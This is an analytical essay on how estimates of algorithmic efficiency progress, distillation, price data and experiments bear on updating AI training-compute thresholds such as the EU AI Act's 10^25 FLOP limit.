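The second row applies to closed models such as Claude, whose compute outsiders have generally overestimated, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. For large proprietary models, the "Secret Sauce" study relied on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a website about AI, because it found no other source. GPT-4.5, one of the models in its data, has a recorded compute of 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP and looks inefficient for an OpenAI model. Either real inefficiency or an overestimate of its compute could explain this.

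Excluding such models avoids the guesswork, and the "Secret Sauce" study's main conclusions held when it left out those with LifeArchitect.ai estimates. But if the companies that keep their compute secret are also improving fastest, a dataset without their models will underestimate progress at the frontier. Outsiders can't check this because they would need the undisclosed figures to make the comparison.

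Leaving out the compute used in later training, as in the third row, makes progress look faster in estimates based on benchmarks. This error was small for older models. Where developers reported token counts for both pretraining and fine-tuning, the "Secret Sauce" study found that fine-tuning added only modestly to the total. Reinforcement learning can use far more compute, and Epoch AI finds too little public data to estimate how fast its compute use is growing. Estimates based on pretraining loss avoid this error because they leave out both the compute used in later training and its benefits.

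Distillation makes progress look faster than it is because the usual accounting covers only the student model. DistilBERT seems to have cut training compute by 97%, but developers first had to train the original BERT. Together, the two models took 103% of BERT's training compute. Dividing BERT's compute equally among ten students of that size would bring each student's total to 13% of the original, a nearly eightfold reduction. The correct figure depends on how many models a teacher helps to train, which outsiders rarely know.

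The same problem arises when developers use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. It may even affect leading models, since Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, so distillation is probably not the whole explanation. But they can only exclude known cases, and developers may not disclose that they trained on another model's outputs.

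## Using an old estimate to set a compute limit today

Anyone setting a limit on training compute has to start from what models could do at an earlier date, then guess how much less compute the same ability needs now. Progress compounds, so any error in the guess grows with every month since that date.

### Carrying a limit forward

Suppose a limit was right when the evidence behind it ended, meaning that nobody could reach a certain ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year, the limit that does the same job today is

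new limit = old limit / (annual efficiency factor)^(years since the evidence ended)

The data in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* end in March 2025, about 1.7 years before December 2026. The study's results imply about 3.5-fold progress a year, and 3.5^1.7 is about 8, so the limit should now be about an eighth of what it was. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, which counts later training, is 10-fold a year, and would make the limit about a fiftieth of what it was. His 80% interval, 2-fold to 50-fold a year, would mean dividing the limit by anywhere from about 3 to about 770.

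The table applies these rates to a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, first with the actual delay and then with a delay of six months.

| Annual factor | Divisor after 1.7 years | New limit (FLOP) | Divisor after 6 months | New limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.5 | 8.4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 50 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 | 770 | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

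On a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in the divisor is the uncertainty in the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years. The top of Ho's interval is 5 times the bottom for six months of progress, 25 times for one year, and about 240 times for 1.7 years. Data up to June 2026 would therefore make the range for today's limit much narrower, even if the yearly rate remained just as uncertain.

Most of the disagreement is about the average rate of progress, and an error in the average repeats every year. If the errors were instead independent from year to year, fast and slow years would partly cancel out and the uncertainty would grow more slowly.

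The years in the formula run from the last check against real models, which is later than the rate's reference date. The 3.5-fold rate is centred on January 2024, so using it for 2026 assumes that the pace hasn't changed. If progress had sped up from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year at the start of 2026, the limit should have fallen about 22-fold since March 2025 instead of 8-fold. Outsiders could hardly have detected such a change by December.

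The fast end of the range becomes implausible over longer delays. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At 10 times a year, the newer methods would be about a million times as efficient, which he finds hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. At 50 times a year, they would be about ten billion times as efficient. Progress might be that fast for a short period, but it is unlikely to stay that fast for many years, so the formula probably overstates the uncertainty over such long delays.

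A limit also continues to go out of date after lawmakers adopt it. If it is right on its first day, it will be too high by a full year's progress after a year. To stay strict enough for that whole year, a limit adopted now would have to start about 29 times below the March 2025 figure if algorithmic progress is 3.5 times a year, or about 500 times below it if progress is 10 times a year. Lawmakers could instead write a yearly reduction into the rule, but they would have to fix the rate in advance.

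### Too loose or too strict

If progress is really 10 times a year and a regulator assumes 3.5, the limit will be six times too high after 1.7 years. If the two rates are swapped, it will be six times too low. The two errors are the same size in compute, but they differ when converted into time at the true rate of progress.

| Assumed factor | True factor | Error in the limit | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
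| 3.5 | 10 | 6 times too high | 9 months out of date |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6 times too low | 17 months ahead |
| 2 | 50 | 240 times too high | 17 months out of date |
| 50 | 2 | 240 times too low | 8 years ahead |

Underestimating progress can leave the limit at most 1.7 years out of date, which is the error from making no adjustment at all. Overestimating it can cause an error of any size, and in the last row the regulator would restrict models that won't reach the ability in question for another eight years.

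The harm from a wrong limit also depends on whether regulators can notice and correct the error, which weakens the apparent case for a low guess. When a limit is too loose, developers can train models above the intended ability without any oversight, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The regulator may not notice, because developers don't have to report models below the limit. Regulators tend to discover when a reporting limit is too strict, because they examine the models just above it and find them harmless. They can then raise the limit.

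If an outright ban is too strict, it may prevent anyone from training the models that would show the limit could safely be raised, and it burdens developers much more than extra paperwork would.

A regulator can allow for this by deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The next table gives the divisor that minimises the expected harm, assuming that Ho's interval describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the harm from an error is proportional to its size in orders of magnitude.

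| Which error costs more | Divisor after 1.7 years | Divisor after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict, three times as much | 12 | 2.1 |
| Neither | 50 | 3.2 |
| Too loose, three times as much | 210 | 4.8 |

People who agree about the rate of progress but disagree about the downsides would choose limits that differ by a factor of 18 if they used the older evidence, but by a factor of only 2.3 if they used evidence six months old. Using newer data would therefore resolve part of what looks like a disagreement about values.

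### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold and provides for updating it as algorithms improve. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and classifies such a model as posing systemic risk. Paragraph 3 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

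The article doesn't give a rate of progress, a method for measuring it or a timetable. The law's explanatory preamble adds, in *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk), that the Commission's AI regulator, the AI Office, should consult scientists, industry and civil society.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans for an update. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi dated the threshold to 2023 and wrote that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. If 10²⁵ FLOP was right at the end of 2023,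 the equivalent threshold three years later is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP if algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5 times a year, or 10²² FLOP if it grows 10 times a year.

Yet France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold, to ease the burden on local firms. Either change can be defended, depending on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as leading developers use more compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year, which over 1.7 years would raise a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁶. To keep the level of danger fixed over the same period, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴, even if algorithms improved at the slower rate of 3.5 times a year.

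Those two thresholds are about 130 times apart, far more than the sixfold gap between assuming 3.5 and assuming 10. The Commission therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before a better estimate of progress can help much. The higher threshold could also fail to serve its purpose, since according to Anthropic it would miss most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier.

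Another difficulty is that the word "cumulative" suggests that reinforcement learning and other later training count towards the threshold, but most estimates of algorithmic progress are based on records of pretraining compute.

The Act doesn't rely on compute alone, which limits the harm from using an old estimate. Evaluations can directly establish that a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact at any level of compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

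Such tests could help update the threshold without any estimate of the rate of progress. If evaluators find a single model that reaches the dangerous ability with known training compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is too high to catch that ability, and this evidence is as recent as the model. But failing to find such a model doesn't show that the threshold is low enough, because the most efficient developers may not disclose their compute.

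### Old and new methods side by side

Experiments could also replace the long wait for released models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, November 2025) argued that researchers had already learned most of what they could from existing records. It proposed several kinds of experiment to help determine whether automated AI research could accelerate itself. One would vary algorithms and training data separately. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they innovate. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

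The first and third designs are directly relevant to setting a compute limit. An experimenter would take a complete training recipe from, say, early 2025 and another from late 2026, train models of several sizes with each, and compare the compute needed to reach the same score. This requires only two recipes, not years of releases. Because the experimenter sets the compute, developers' choices can't bias the comparison. The result would be a direct estimate of the divisor for that period, without compounding a yearly rate.

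The main obstacle to confirming progress directly is the amount of compute it takes. A thousand chips, each running at 30% of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would take about 39 days to train one model with 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching that model with the older recipe would take ten months if the recipe needed 8 times as much compute, and more than five years if it needed 50 times as much. The faster progress has been, the more compute it takes to confirm. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing innovations at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

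Smaller runs take less compute, but they can miss gains that grow with scale. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could attribute less than a 10-fold gain to the innovations they tested, and they estimated that the rest of the literature added less than another 10-fold. The combined gain is less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year. The 22,000-fold gain extrapolated from the 2024 regression works out to about 2.5 times a year. Over 1.7 years, a compute limit would fall to about half its original value at the first rate and to just over a fifth at the second.

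Some innovations may not improve small models at all. Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, although it matters a great deal for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He also cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on ideas that look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones.

Secrecy adds to the delay because outsiders can only test recipes that developers publish. A regulator could cut the delay to weeks by requiring the leading companies to compare each new model with last year's scaling curve and report the result. The regulator would have to specify the older recipe, the scale and the tests, because each affects the result. It would also need to check the figures, because companies might understate their progress to avoid a lower limit.

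### What prices can add

Prices are available much sooner than compute figures. On the day a developer releases a model, anyone can look up its price per token, count the tokens it uses on a test and calculate the cost of a given score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the Epoch AI study that found a 13-fold annual fall in prices. In one of the paper's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell in less than 18 months from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The paper came out in September 2026, only a few months after the newer model in that comparison.

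But users pay a price for running a model, while a compute limit applies to training it. Price and training compute can move in opposite directions. The cost of running a model depends mainly on how many parameters it has, while training compute also depends on how much text it processes. If a developer gets the same performance from half as many parameters by training on four times as much text, each answer costs about half as much to produce but training takes twice the compute. If better text lets a developer train a model of the same size on half as many tokens, training compute halves and the price needn't change.

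Prices also fall when chips improve or companies accept lower profits. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to remove these effects, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They used a regression to estimate how the cost of running a benchmark varied with the score and the date, including only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. To limit the effect of profit margins, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Finally, they divided the fall in cost by the improvement in hardware.

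| Benchmark and models | Annual fall in price | After removing hardware | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all models | 5.3-fold | 3.7-fold | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, open-weight | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| AIME mathematics, all models | 11.7-fold | 8.2-fold | 3.7 to 18 |
| AIME mathematics, open-weight | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.4 to 7.9 |

The two open-weight results agree on about 3-fold progress a year. The choice of hardware correction hardly affects this. *The Price of Progress* assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which means performance per dollar grows 1.43-fold. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which would lower both results to 3.1-fold.

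The choice of models matters far more. With all open-weight models included, the GPQA Diamond price falls only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than hardware alone would explain. *The Price of Progress* suggests that developers of the other models were aiming for speed or different abilities, so their prices are weak evidence of the cheapest way to reach a score. That is reasonable, but the 3-fold result then depends on a small group of record-setting models. The data also ended a year before December 2026, so this estimate isn't much more current than those based on training compute.

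Estimates of how fast prices fall also depend heavily on when the price is measured. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They think companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* shows the same pattern, with falls of 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how they accounted for companies that sell at a loss, since investors would then be paying for part of the fall.

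Using a price series to measure training efficiency could therefore make a compute limit badly wrong. Over 1.7 years, a 13-fold annual rate would cut the limit by a factor of 78, while the adjusted 3.2-fold rate would cut it by a factor of about 7.

A broader price index gives a much lower figure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined more than 21,000 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by a factor of 1.7 a year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4), or about 40%. The index covers the whole market instead of the cheapest model for each score, and it doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and couldn't be used to test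 the 13-fold figure.

Zhu's result also depends on benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. Removing six suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but lowered the estimated annual fall from 40% to 29%. A rate of progress depends on the distances between models on the index, which can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

Even the most recent price data can fail to reflect a change in the pace of progress. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheaper or more capable models entered the market. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall, while the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index kept rising. A regulator who relied on the price index that summer would have had no reason to lower the limit.
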